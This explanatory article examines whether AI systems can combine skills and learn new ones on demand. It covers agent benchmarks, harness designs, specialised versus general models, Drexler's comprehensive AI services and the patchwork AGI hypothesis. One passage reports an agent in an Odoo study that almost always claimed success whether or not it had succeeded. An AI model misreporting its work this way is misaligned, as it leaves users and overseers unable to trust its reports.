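# Can AI systems combine their capabilities and learn new skills on demand, and would that be general intelligence?

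## What it means for an AI system to combine capabilities and learn new skills

In AI research, a skill is a reusable ability to do one kind of task, such as reversing a string of letters or querying a database. Composition means using two or more skills together on a task that none of them solves alone. Some researchers expect specialised AI models to be replaced by systems that combine their skills without help and learn new ones whenever a task requires it. Others expect generality to come from linking many limited systems. Some think it requires a kind of learning after release that current systems lack, and others think specialised models will last.

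Most of the systems discussed here are built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text word by word (strictly, in fragments of words). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network that are set by training and normally stay fixed after release. Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting each next word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model attempts tasks without example answers to copy, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

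A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a model in a harness that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026), a review of this software, describes the agent's work as a loop in which the model receives the current state of the task and picks an action, then the harness executes the action and returns the result to the model for the next round.

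### Using, combining and acquiring a skill

Suppose that a company asks an agent to reconcile its accounts in a program the agent has never encountered. Reconciling means comparing two records of the same money, finding where they differ, and explaining or correcting the difference. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) presents 160 bookkeeping tasks, 61 of them reconciliations, set in ten invented companies with their own accounting systems, spreadsheets and PDFs. It also describes in detail one attempt at a practice task, in which the agent had to reconcile a firm's ledger of costs advanced for clients with its general ledger, and check whether the firm had classified those costs correctly.

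The agent, running on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.1, listed the files, opened the workbooks, filtered the ledger for one client's case and wrote a short program to look for misplaced bills. It found that both ledgers had a zero balance and so agreed, and it reported a labelling mistake of $2,950. It missed the main error in the task, which was $23,500 of attorneys' fees that the firm had booked as an expense instead of as advances. The agent had retrieved the bills but never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees from the client, and it took the zero balance as proof that nothing was wrong. Its answer met 11 of 24 marking criteria.

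The agent had no trouble using individual skills, such as opening a workbook or filtering a table. Finding the $23,500 required combining skills, because the bills, the authorisation and the empty account each look harmless alone. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models, and none involved the use of a tool. Depending on the model, 59 to 79 per cent were failures of reasoning. Often the agent had the right documents and even the right intermediate figures, but applied the wrong basis to them. This only loosely suggests that combining skills is a separate difficulty, because their "reasoning" category also includes plain errors of accounting judgement.

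Acquiring a skill is a separate ability, and these tasks hardly tested it, because the harness supplied 91 ready-made tools. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) came closer to testing it. The researchers built a fictional company inside Odoo, a program for running a business, and gave an agent a command line, the database password and rough examples of five kinds of record, but no full documentation. The agent had to work out how Odoo stores orders, stock and vendors by writing scripts and reading the output. On ten easy tasks, such as choosing the cheapest vendor or issuing an invoice, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, reliably scored above 80 per cent, but performance broke down as the researchers added constraints.

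It is hard to say how much of the agent's success on the easy tasks was learning. Odoo has more than 12 million users, and the model's pretraining data very probably included text about it, so the agent may have recalled part of what it seemed to discover. Any test of skill acquisition has this problem unless its designers invent the program as well as the company.

### Why combinations outnumber training examples

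He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, give composition an exact form. They treat a skill as a function that turns an input into an output, and a task as a graph. Each node in the graph is one use of a skill, and an arrow runs from one node to another where the output of the former has to go into the input of the latter. Three shapes follow, in rising order of difficulty:

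- A chain that repeats one skill, as when a bookkeeper posts two hundred invoices in a row. An early slip spoils everything after it. An agent that gets each posting right 99 times in 100, with independent errors, gets all two hundred right only about 13 times in 100.
- A chain of different skills: read an invoice, convert the currency, post the amount. Here each output must also suit the next skill's input.
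- A graph that branches and merges. The agent totals the bank statement, totals the ledger, and then compares them, so it has to recover a result from well before the last step.

No developer could train a model on every combination of skills. A list of 1,000 skills contains 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 sets of three (1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ 6), and more than 41 billion sets of four. Someone who wrote one practice example a minute, day and night, would need about 316 years to cover the sets of three once.

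*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) argues that a model competent at even 10 per cent of the combinations of *k* skills must have acquired some that its training text never contained. This is because the number of combinations grows roughly as the *k*-th power of the number of skills, and soon far exceeds the amount of training text. The ability to solve new combinations of familiar skills without training on those combinations is called compositional generalisation.

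The argument is conditional, and the count alone cannot establish that any model meets the condition. The figure of 166 million is also only a rough estimate of the number of combinations. Most sets of three skills never occur together in a real task, which lowers the number, but the order in which a task uses the skills also matters, and counting each order separately multiplies the number by six. With either correction, there would still be too many combinations to train on each one. The idea predates today's agents. The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* argued that situations are combinations of an almost infinite set of pieces, that programmers cannot anticipate them, and that a machine must therefore learn the pieces and put them together itself.

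### Where combination happens

An agent can combine skills in four places, and a claim that "the system" composes often leaves open which of them did the work.

A neural network can combine capabilities inside its weights while it computes an answer. Zhou and colleagues note that this is fast, needs no outside lookups, and lets one model cover many tasks. But it is also hard to inspect, because the relevant knowledge is spread across billions of weights.

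The context is a second place, containing the text and other input a model can take into account at one time, such as the request, the documents and the results of earlier steps. When the reconciling agent reads a trial balance and then a settlement summary, both are in the context, so the model can compare them. Space in the context is limited, though, and Zhou and colleagues cite the finding that models retrieve facts from the middle of a long input much less accurately.

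A harness combines a model's capabilities through code. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, contrast two designs. In the usual design, the harness adds every action and result to a growing record, and the model must choose its next step from the whole record. In the other, the long material stays outside the context as data, and the model writes a program that cuts it into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh model call and assembles the answers. To sort ten thousand payments by type, such a program might send them out fifty at a time and add up the labels. Each call then involves only a familiar kind of input, even if no one ever trained the model on a job of that size. Zhang and colleagues call this property "locally in-distribution", and they apply the phrase broadly, to any input to which a model can reasonably respond.

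Several agents can also divide a task among themselves. One agent looks up what another can do, sends it part of the work in an agreed format and receives the result. This is hard to distinguish from a single model working in a harness, since a "subagent" is often the same model with an empty context. The distinction matters more when the agents run on different models or belong to different firms, because then no single component has the combined ability.

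Researchers disagree about how much the harness contributes. Zhou and colleagues hold that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing a model's surroundings rather than the model itself. Benchek and colleagues ran eight models in two harnesses, one of which could hand work to subagents, and found that scores differed by 1.2 percentage points on average between the two. But both harnesses supplied the same basic tools, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a model would perform without any.

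### Where a system keeps what it has learned

If the agent learns by the end of the month which Odoo field holds a vendor's country, that lesson could be stored in any of three places until the next month.

To store something new in a model's weights, a developer must train the model further or edit it. Zhou and colleagues note that changing even a single fact risks side effects on other abilities, and training on something new can erase old abilities, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting.

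In-context learning means getting better at a task from material in the context, without any change to the model's weights. The improvement is immediate, but it lasts only as long as the material stays in the context. Unless something else saves what the model learned, every new session begins with what Zhou and colleagues call "partial amnesia".

External files persist after a session ends, and writing to them does not change the model's weights. *SkillSmith* (2026) describes an agent that keeps the model fixed and adds to three external stores: written skills, tools, and a record of modifications that failed in combination. A written skill has to be loaded into the context in full, whereas a tool needs only a short description there, and its code runs outside. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) reports a similar practice, in which agents turn successful stretches of work into small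 programs and reuse them elsewhere.

The most common such file is the skill file, which contains written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task requires them. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the stored module itself a skill and give it four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which other programs can call it. This usage can be confusing, because an agent can have a skill file without having the skill. The file gives the agent an ability only when the harness loads it at the right moment and the model follows it correctly.

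### What "autonomously" and "on demand" add

To learn new skills on demand, an AI system must detect which ability it lacks for a task, acquire it, and check that it works, all without an engineer's help. Claiming that a system can do this goes further than claiming that software can gain new abilities, since engineers have always been able to add them.

*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes one way for an agent to create a new skill. The agent first writes the skill's instruction file, then plans and generates the accompanying scripts, reference material and tests. A failed test can trigger a revision. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) studies a longer cycle. In each round, the agent chooses whether to try a new approach, refine its best one or repair a fault. One component picks stored skills that may help, another writes the solution, and an evaluator runs and scores it. The agent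 then decides whether it learned anything worth saving as a skill.

Checking looks like the weakest of the three steps. The autoresearch cycle gets its score from a benchmark, which ordinary office work does not provide. An agent can instead write tests for its own skill, but if it misunderstands the task, both the skill and the test can contain the same mistake. Ivanov and colleagues observed an agent working without a reliable check. Company policy allowed orders only from American vendors, and the agent's script looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the vendors' names, although the database had a field for the country. The script ran without error. The business software, Odoo, rejects malformed entries but does not flag policy violations, and the agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded.

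### Four questions of fact

Rival views of how AI will develop differ on four questions that experiments can address. A good result on one does not imply a good result on the others. For example, an agent might learn to use Odoo in one session but retain nothing for the next. Even good results on all four would not settle what to call general intelligence, which the AI researcher François Chollet, for example, formally defines by how efficiently a system acquires skills.

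- *Can a model combine skills that it has only learned separately?* If it cannot, developers have to train on the combinations themselves, and a specialised model that covers the few thousand that matter in its field looks like the better investment.
- *Can a system extend itself with tools, code and written instructions?* Those who expect generality from linked parts need this to work, since it lets ability grow after release while the weights stay as they are.
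- *Can a system master an unfamiliar task as it works?* "Unfamiliar" here means out-of-distribution, that is, unlike the examples in the model's training. An agent that only recombines what it knows may still fail when a task requires something it has never had.
- *Can a system keep what it has learned?* Continual learning is the acquisition of new skills one after another during use without loss of the old ones. The view that a system which stops learning after training cannot be general rests largely on the claim that present systems do not have it.

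## Whether general learners will replace specialised models

Developers can make an AI system good at many tasks by training it on each task separately, or by training it to handle new tasks with little or no further training. Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, called these the task-based approach and the generalisation-based approach in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Either could produce intelligence as the AI researcher Shane Legg defines it, the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. Ngo expected the generalisation-based approach to prevail wherever data for a task are scarce.

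### The argument from scarce data

Ngo concedes that training a system for a specific task works well where developers can gather plenty of data. He expected this approach to produce superhuman self-driving cars before any general system did. With the right data, it might even automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics.

Other jobs offer few examples to learn from. A chief executive sets a strategy, hires people and writes speeches, and how to do each well depends on the industry, the size of the company and much else. Because every company is different and a strategy can take years to succeed or fail, a developer could never collect enough cases to train a model directly on this job.

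People still learn such jobs, although neither evolution nor childhood trained them to run companies. Ngo argues that they reuse skills they acquired on other tasks, above all the skill of finding structure that different situations share. Some researchers reply that human generality is an illusion. Ngo's example of a machine doing something similar was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained only to predict the next word, and which then did well on other language tasks without training on them. A system that reuses skills this way can attempt work for which no training set exists.

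This argument supports only partial replacement, with general learners doing the jobs that have little data and specialised models keeping tasks like driving, where data are plentiful. Ngo also treated the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, because the boundaries between tasks are partly a matter of choice. Anyone who expects general learners to win everywhere needs a further reason to think they will catch up on data-rich tasks too.

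The usual source for that reason is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that when researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, it does better at first but then stops improving. Methods that can use ever more computation then overtake it, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

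Sutton's examples support general methods, but a general method can produce a specialised system. The machine that won in 1997 used search, which works in many games, but it could only play chess. A developer can accept Sutton's lesson in full and use it to train a hundred specialised models. Researchers also dispute how much human design the winning methods still contain. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied that image-recognition networks succeed partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton himself does not endorse everything that companies now do in the name of scale. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about their new company, reports that both men want agents that learn continuously from their own experience and that they consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

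### The bet on very many checkable tasks

The large AI companies now base their training plans on this argument. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the approach fairly, then disputes it, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). The companies train models by RL on millions of tasks whose results a program can check, in thousands of practice environments. An environment might contain software with a missing feature. A thousand copies of an agent try to add the feature, each in its own copy of the software, and tests show which succeeded. The companies are betting that a model trained on enough such tasks will learn general problem-solving, such as how to keep making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

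Supporters of the bet answer two common objections. The first is that these models learn inefficiently, needing by Patel's estimate about a million times as much data as a person. Supporters reply that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The second is that the weights stay fixed after release, so the model cannot learn a job by doing it. Supporters reply that in-context learning may be enough if the context can hold a new employee's first six months of experience.

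Patel's own objection is about what a model fails to learn from its use after release, but he also calls it an "open empirical question" whether training on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. The answer matters because the jobs in Ngo's argument are also the hardest to turn into exercises. No company can run a thousand copies of the same election campaign, or wait ten years to score an attempt at building a business. Better coding scores are weak evidence for the bet, since the companies train on coding. Stronger evidence would have to come from tasks unlike any in the practice environments.

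### A general model against a specialised one

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) makes an unusually direct comparison between a specialised system and a general one. The specialised system, o1-ioi, was a version of the general model o1 that OpenAI had prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The general system was o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI has since replaced both systems several times.

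To specialise o1-ioi, OpenAI first gave the model more RL on hard programming problems. Engineers then designed a procedure for the contest, in which the system split each problem into its scored parts and generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part. It wrote test inputs, ran the candidates on them and grouped those with identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using a scoring rule that the engineers had tuned on earlier Olympiads, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

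With o3, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It sampled 1,024 answers to each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. During RL, o3 had also developed its own way of checking answers, often writing a slow but simple program for a problem and comparing the results with those of its fast one.

At the 2024 Olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, when a gold medal required about 360. Choosing 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the hand-made selection was worth 57 points. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems under the same limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64. The company also simulated contests on CodeForces, a website that rates competitive programmers, and those results separate the contributions of training and strategy:

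| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with further training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full hand-made strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1, while o3 scored 1,051 points above o1 without specialisation. Moving to the next general model therefore gained about twice as many points as specialising the old one. But the comparison cannot show that generality was the cause, because OpenAI had given o3 more RL, and the version that attempted the Olympiad problems also had more recent training data. The paper gives no score for o3 with o1-ioi's strategy added, so it is unclear whether specialisation had stopped helping or o3 was simply a better model.

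Although o3 had made one hand-made strategy unnecessary, later work with other models suggests that such strategies still help. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Their method generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn, much as o1-ioi did. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model trained across several subjects, but its developers still added a special procedure for the Olympiad, with up to 50 rounds per part and 40 candidate programs in each round. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes training that is specialised too, from the choice of problems to the final correction of answers.

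Medicine provides more recent comparisons, and they conflict. *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 language models on text from clinical practice and found no advantage for the specialised medical ones. The best specialised model came 14th, although it beat several larger general models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which three general models outperformed two specialised clinical tools. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lists a published objection that the evaluation's limited benchmarks restrict what can be concluded from it.

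Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, and had 149 physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which system wrote them. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 percentage points, the Claude and Gemini models scored close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored minus 21.1.

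The result calls for caution because the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, the company sent out the surveys, and about half the physicians had accounts with it. OpenEvidence's advantage was smaller among physicians without accounts, and it fell to 14.1 points on accuracy when the questions came from a public benchmark. The physicians also judged only which answer looked more accurate, and they spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison. Still, OpenEvidence came out ahead in every subgroup, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the whole result.

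The findings may conflict partly because "specialised" can describe either a model or a whole product. *BRIDGE* compared models, whereas Feng and colleagues compared products and credited the result to "targeted engineering and customization". OpenEvidence's lead was largest on the quality of its sources, which depends heavily on what a product retrieves and how it cites that material. A specialised product can also use general models. Doctorina, the clinical system in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, is a layer of medical software around language models. General models could therefore replace medical models while medical products remain in use.

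### The case for specialised models

Much of the work that companies give to AI systems is narrow and repetitive. A company that uses a general model for that work pays on every call for abilities it does not use.

Microsoft-Decision-1, released in October 2026, is highly specialised. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (2026) explains that it takes a situation, a question and a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer. It does not hold conversations or write summaries. An agent can use it to decide whether to retry a step, and a support desk can use it to sort complaints. Microsoft's Xbox researchers used it to categorise more than 10,000 pieces of player feedback, and reported quality competitive with that of GPT-6 Sol, a general OpenAI model, at more than 14 times the speed and a two-hundredth of the cost.

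These are Microsoft's own figures, and NDTV Profit's *Microsoft’s Decision-1 AI Model Claims 35x Faster Speed Than GPT-6 Sol* notes that nobody had verified them independently. Microsoft charges $0.042 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and nothing for output. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol, a newer version of the OpenAI model, at $2 per million input tokens, about 48 times Microsoft's price, and $10 per million output tokens. Cloudflare launched a model similar to Microsoft's in the same week, according to PYMNTS. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* reports that by November a third, from Baseten, had beaten Microsoft's and Google's in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis.

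A fixed list of answers also makes a model easier to check. Suppose a bank labels 2,000 of its own past cases and finds that the model gets 3 per cent of them wrong. If future cases resemble those, the bank can be fairly confident that the true error rate is between about 2.3 and 3.7 per cent. It can also have the software act only on answers above a chosen probability and send the rest to a person. This advantage comes from the fixed task, since the bank could test a general model on the same list. But a bank that holds the weights of a small model can keep using the version it tested, whereas the supplier of a general model may withdraw it.

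Researchers at Nvidia argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models suit agents better than large general ones. They count a model as small if it runs fast enough on an ordinary consumer device to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than ten billion weights. They argue that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a large model can do, because its harness repeatedly sends similar kinds of request and needs answers in one exact format. They think a small model trained on those requests would be enough, and estimate that running one costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running a large one.

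They also describe how a company could switch to small models. It would record its agent's requests to the large model and the replies until it had 10,000 to 100,000 examples. After removing private data, it would group the requests by type, train a small model for each common type, and repeat the process as new records came in. The small models could learn by imitating the large model's answers.

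One objection to small specialised models is that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, however narrow the task. The Nvidia researchers reply that further training can make a small model reliable enough for its task, and that agents break complex problems into pieces too simple for broad understanding to matter. That reply assumes that something else breaks the problems up. Most failures of the best models in the bookkeeping trials by Benchek and colleagues were in reasoning, where small specialists would help least. The Nvidia researchers estimate that small models could reliably handle 40 to 70 per cent of the requests in three open-source agents, but they based this on reading how the agents work and did not swap in small models to measure the results.

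### Which systems can do the work, and which people will use

People may choose a cheaper system even when a general one can do the task. GPT-6 Sol can sort player feedback, for example, but Microsoft argues for its own model on price and speed. People may also pay for a general system on a task where a specialised one is slightly better, because one system is simpler to buy and maintain than twenty.

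Small general models can also be cheap to run. In *Small Models Have Arrived*, the software engineer Calvin French-Owen (2026) describes using GPT-5.6 Luna, a small general model, to research a reader's interests and build a personal news page. The job cost about $0.10, compared with about $1 on earlier models. One person's trial is weak evidence, but it shows why the price gap between general and specialised models may narrow. If general models become cheap enough, using a specialised model will no longer save enough money to justify training and testing it.

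A model that costs less per call can also cost more overall, because mistakes cost money. Suppose that a general model costs one cent per case and a specialist costs a two-hundredth of that, which saves just under a cent. If the specialist makes one extra mistake in every 50 cases, and each mistake costs a dollar to correct, the extra mistakes cost two cents per case, so the general model is cheaper. In a report by Inc. Russia, Chenyu Zhao, a co-founder of Fireworks AI, which sells customised open models, recommends comparing the cost of each successfully completed task, since errors and repeated requests can wipe out the savings. He also recommends using powerful models for planning and unusual problems, and cheaper ones for most routine operations.

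Microsoft already sells one such mixture through its Model Router, which Patrick Widjaja describes on the company's site as a trained language model that sends each prompt to the most suitable model. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and a large one for the hardest cases. In the reverse arrangement, a general model runs the task and calls specialised models as tools.

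Science gives the clearest reasons for a general model to call a specialist. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, having learned from a large public archive of measured structures. Ngo conceded that task-based training suits this sort of task, which has plentiful data and a well-defined answer. A general model can help a biologist decide which protein to study and then call AlphaFold for the shape, without having to learn what AlphaFold learned. *OptiMind* (2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, describes a specialist outside science, a small language model that turns a planning problem described in ordinary words into equations for a separate program to solve.

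When systems mix general and specialised models, it is hard to say whether one kind has replaced the other. Many specialised models are also derived from general ones. Microsoft made Decision-1 by further training Qwen3.5-9B, a general model from Alibaba, and Nvidia's proposed specialists could learn by imitating a larger model. Better general models would then lead to better specialists. If an agent could carry out Nvidia's procedure by itself, recording its own requests and training small models to handle them, a general learner would be making specialists as it needed them.

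### What would settle the matter

A controlled experiment could test whether general systems can do the work of specialised ones, but none of the comparisons above is quite that experiment. Researchers would need tasks that no developer had trained for, and two copies of the same model. They would turn one copy into a specialist by training it on examples of a task, and give the other the same examples in its context. They would repeat the test with ten, a thousand and a hundred thousand examples, where the context can hold them. If Ngo's argument is right, the general copy will do better when examples are few. If it still did better when they were plentiful, cost would be the main reason left to specialise. If the specialist overtook it after only a few hundred examples, most companies would have enough data to benefit from a specialist.

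Whether people will use general or specialised models is a question about spending, and answering it requires several years of records from working systems. The useful figure is the full cost of a correctly completed task, including mistakes and the upkeep of each model. Counting calls alone would exaggerate the role of specialised models, because one may make a thousand small decisions that all depend on a single plan made by a general model. The strongest evidence will come when a better general model is released, and companies either retire their specialised models because the general one is good enough and cheap enough, or train new specialised models from it because specialising is still worth the money.

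## The view that generality comes from combining parts

Even if companies keep using specialised models, those models might together form a general system. An audit firm can examine the books of an international bank even though no one on its staff could do the whole job alone. Some researchers think an AI system could be general in the same way, without containing any general model. It would have to find the right part for each task, combine parts when one is not enough, and build any part that is missing.

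### A service that builds services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, set out this view in the book-length *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service performs a limited task with limited time and resources. A translation system, for example, may draw on deep knowledge of history or chemistry, but only to translate. The full collection, which Drexler calls "comprehensive AI services", includes the service of developing new services. In a talk, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), but doesn't imply a single agent.

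Drexler uses a map of tasks to explain how such a collection would gain a skill on demand. A neural network can turn a task's description into a long list of numbers, which act as coordinates that place similar tasks close together. It can place services on the same map, where each covers a region, and finding a service for a task means finding the nearest region. Drexler cites a search method that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million entries in milliseconds.

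Suppose a freight company needs software to read handwritten customs forms in Georgian, and no tile covers that task. The request goes to a service that fills such gaps. It might take the nearest existing service, perhaps one that reads printed Georgian, and train it further on a few hundred handwritten forms. If that fails, the request goes to a deeper layer that does AI research, trying out different network designs, training methods and datasets. Each deeper layer can handle a wider range of tasks but needs more time, computation and information to produce a result. Most of this work happens only once, because the finished reader becomes a new tile that handles later requests directly.

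In this arrangement, the part that learns is separate from the part that works. Another system builds and tests the customs reader, which never changes itself. That system later replaces the reader with a better version trained on the experience of every copy in use, much as a carmaker can improve its self-driving software with data from a whole fleet. Drexler thinks people overlook this option because they model learning on humans, who must learn a job and do it with the same brain.

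He also expected specialisation to last, because much of human knowledge comes in blocks that have little to do with one another, such as organic chemistry and customer relations. Separate learners can study these at the same time, and the manager of a chemical company needs only a limited knowledge of either. His most striking evidence was a translation system from 2017, a single network containing thousands of small subnetworks of identical design and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the subnetworks specialised in particular features of grammar or meaning, although nobody had assigned them any. But they were all trained together, so the example is better evidence for division of labour in general than for separately built services.

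### Whether the parts can stay limited

Ngo, who expected general learners to win where data are scarce, responded in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Thinking Complete, 2019). He was sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he doubted that the services would stay competitive after that. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can match a unified agent.

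Ngo thought services would be hard to combine because many tasks do not split cleanly. To write his comments on Drexler's ideas, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it as he went and draw on much else that he knew. He could not see how a service that understood the ideas would pass that impression to a service that wrote essays. A network trained end to end, as a single piece, can develop its own internal divisions and ways of passing information between them. Ngo expected divisions that people had to specify, or even just understand, to work much worse. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a hundred services all need to plan and to reason about causes, it takes less work to build those abilities once. A system that had all of them and picked up new tasks quickly would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

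Even good parts need something to choose and combine them. Ngo argued that an overseer able to do this for any task would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods. In that case, the overseer would be the general system, and the parts would be its tools. He guessed that Drexler would say the overseer could also be made of limited services, which leads back to the question of how well tasks can be split.

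In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues against a related proposal to keep AI systems as tools that only compute and advise, while humans approve and carry out every action. Gwern argues that systems trained by RL to act for themselves will be more intelligent, more efficient and worth more money, because every problem is ultimately a problem of choosing actions. Even a research tool has to choose which document to open next and when to stop reading. Ngo saw commercial pressure in the same direction, because a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy one AI system proposes or on the way another carries it out.

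Drexler can accept part of this, since his services may include agents. He denies only that any of them needs broad, long-lasting goals. Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) stresses that the distinction concerns a system's goals, not its knowledge, so a service could know a great deal and still pursue only its current task. Drexler also expected people to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because quality matters more than speed in such decisions, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options. This argument holds only while people can tell good options from bad ones and their competitors leave them time to choose.

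In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), Drexler wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one general language model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that a unified agent would be needlessly complex because its developers would have to build every ability into it. He conceded that language models had weakened that argument significantly, though not decisively, and had made general agents easier to build than he had thought. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* went further, arguing that AI was already moving towards one huge system that acts as a unit. Drexler kept his main claim, pointing out that developers still adapt general models to particular roles through further training and prompts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, describes him as still thinking of AI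 as an ecology of systems.

Given that concession, the "limited parts" may be agents with narrow instructions, few tools and a small budget, each running a model that could attempt almost anything. If every service is the same model in a different role, the generality is in the model. The part of Drexler's view that still holds is then mostly a claim about how people will organise and control that model.

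### General capability in a network of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper mainly about safeguards, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) revive the stronger claim. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that this capability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The agents could belong to many firms, and the network could form without anyone planning it as a whole.

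The hypothesis requires agents with complementary skills, which Tomašev and colleagues expect to come partly from harnesses. A harness designed for one field makes an agent follow the steps that experts in that field expect, which can make it worse at other work. An agent that lacks a skill can pass the task to one that has it, break the task into smaller pieces or, in a market, buy the skill.

They give the example of four agents producing a financial analysis report. Agent A coordinates the work. Agent B, which can search, collects market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses those figures and the news to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

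Suppose the filings show revenue rising from $400 million to $460 million and profit rising from $40 million to $41.4 million. Agent D calculates that revenue grew by 15 per cent while the profit margin fell from 10 to 9 per cent, and Agent B finds a news story about a price war that might explain the lower margin. But according to a footnote, $30 million of the added revenue came from a business the company had just bought. If Agent C passes on only the main table, the report will give growth as 15 per cent, even though the original business grew by only 7.5 per cent. Agent A never opened the filings, so it is unlikely to catch the mistake.

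The example is weak evidence for the hypothesis. A single model with tools for search, document reading and code could attempt the whole report, as the bookkeeping agents did with their 91 tools. If each agent is given only one tool, the group will always have abilities that its members lack. A better example would have agents whose models differ in what they can do with the same tools.

Agents also need a common way to find and instruct one another. Tomašev and colleagues name two shared standards. The Model Context Protocol lets a model use outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents exchange tasks. Connecting 50 agents to 200 tools could take 10,000 separate pieces of software, one for each pair, but a shared standard reduces that to 250, one for each agent and each tool.

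Such standards lower what economists call transaction costs, which here include the costs of finding another agent, explaining the task and checking the result. If a specialist agent would save $2 on a task but costs $3 to find, brief and check, nobody will delegate to it. If that cost falls to 50 cents, delegation becomes worthwhile for this task and many other small ones at once. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the network will stay sparse while these costs are high and could grow very quickly if they approach zero. However, a protocol can only carry what an agent sends, so Agent C's table would arrive in perfect order but without the footnote.

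A network of agents might work like a company, or like a market, where prices guide the members and nobody directs the whole. Tomašev and colleagues draw on philosophers who argue that a group can hold views and aims of its own. Suppose three agents must decide together whether to buy a share, and the rule is to buy only if demand is rising and costs are stable. The first agent believes both, the second believes only that demand is rising, and the third believes only that costs are stable. If the group votes on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the group buys, although two of its three members would not.

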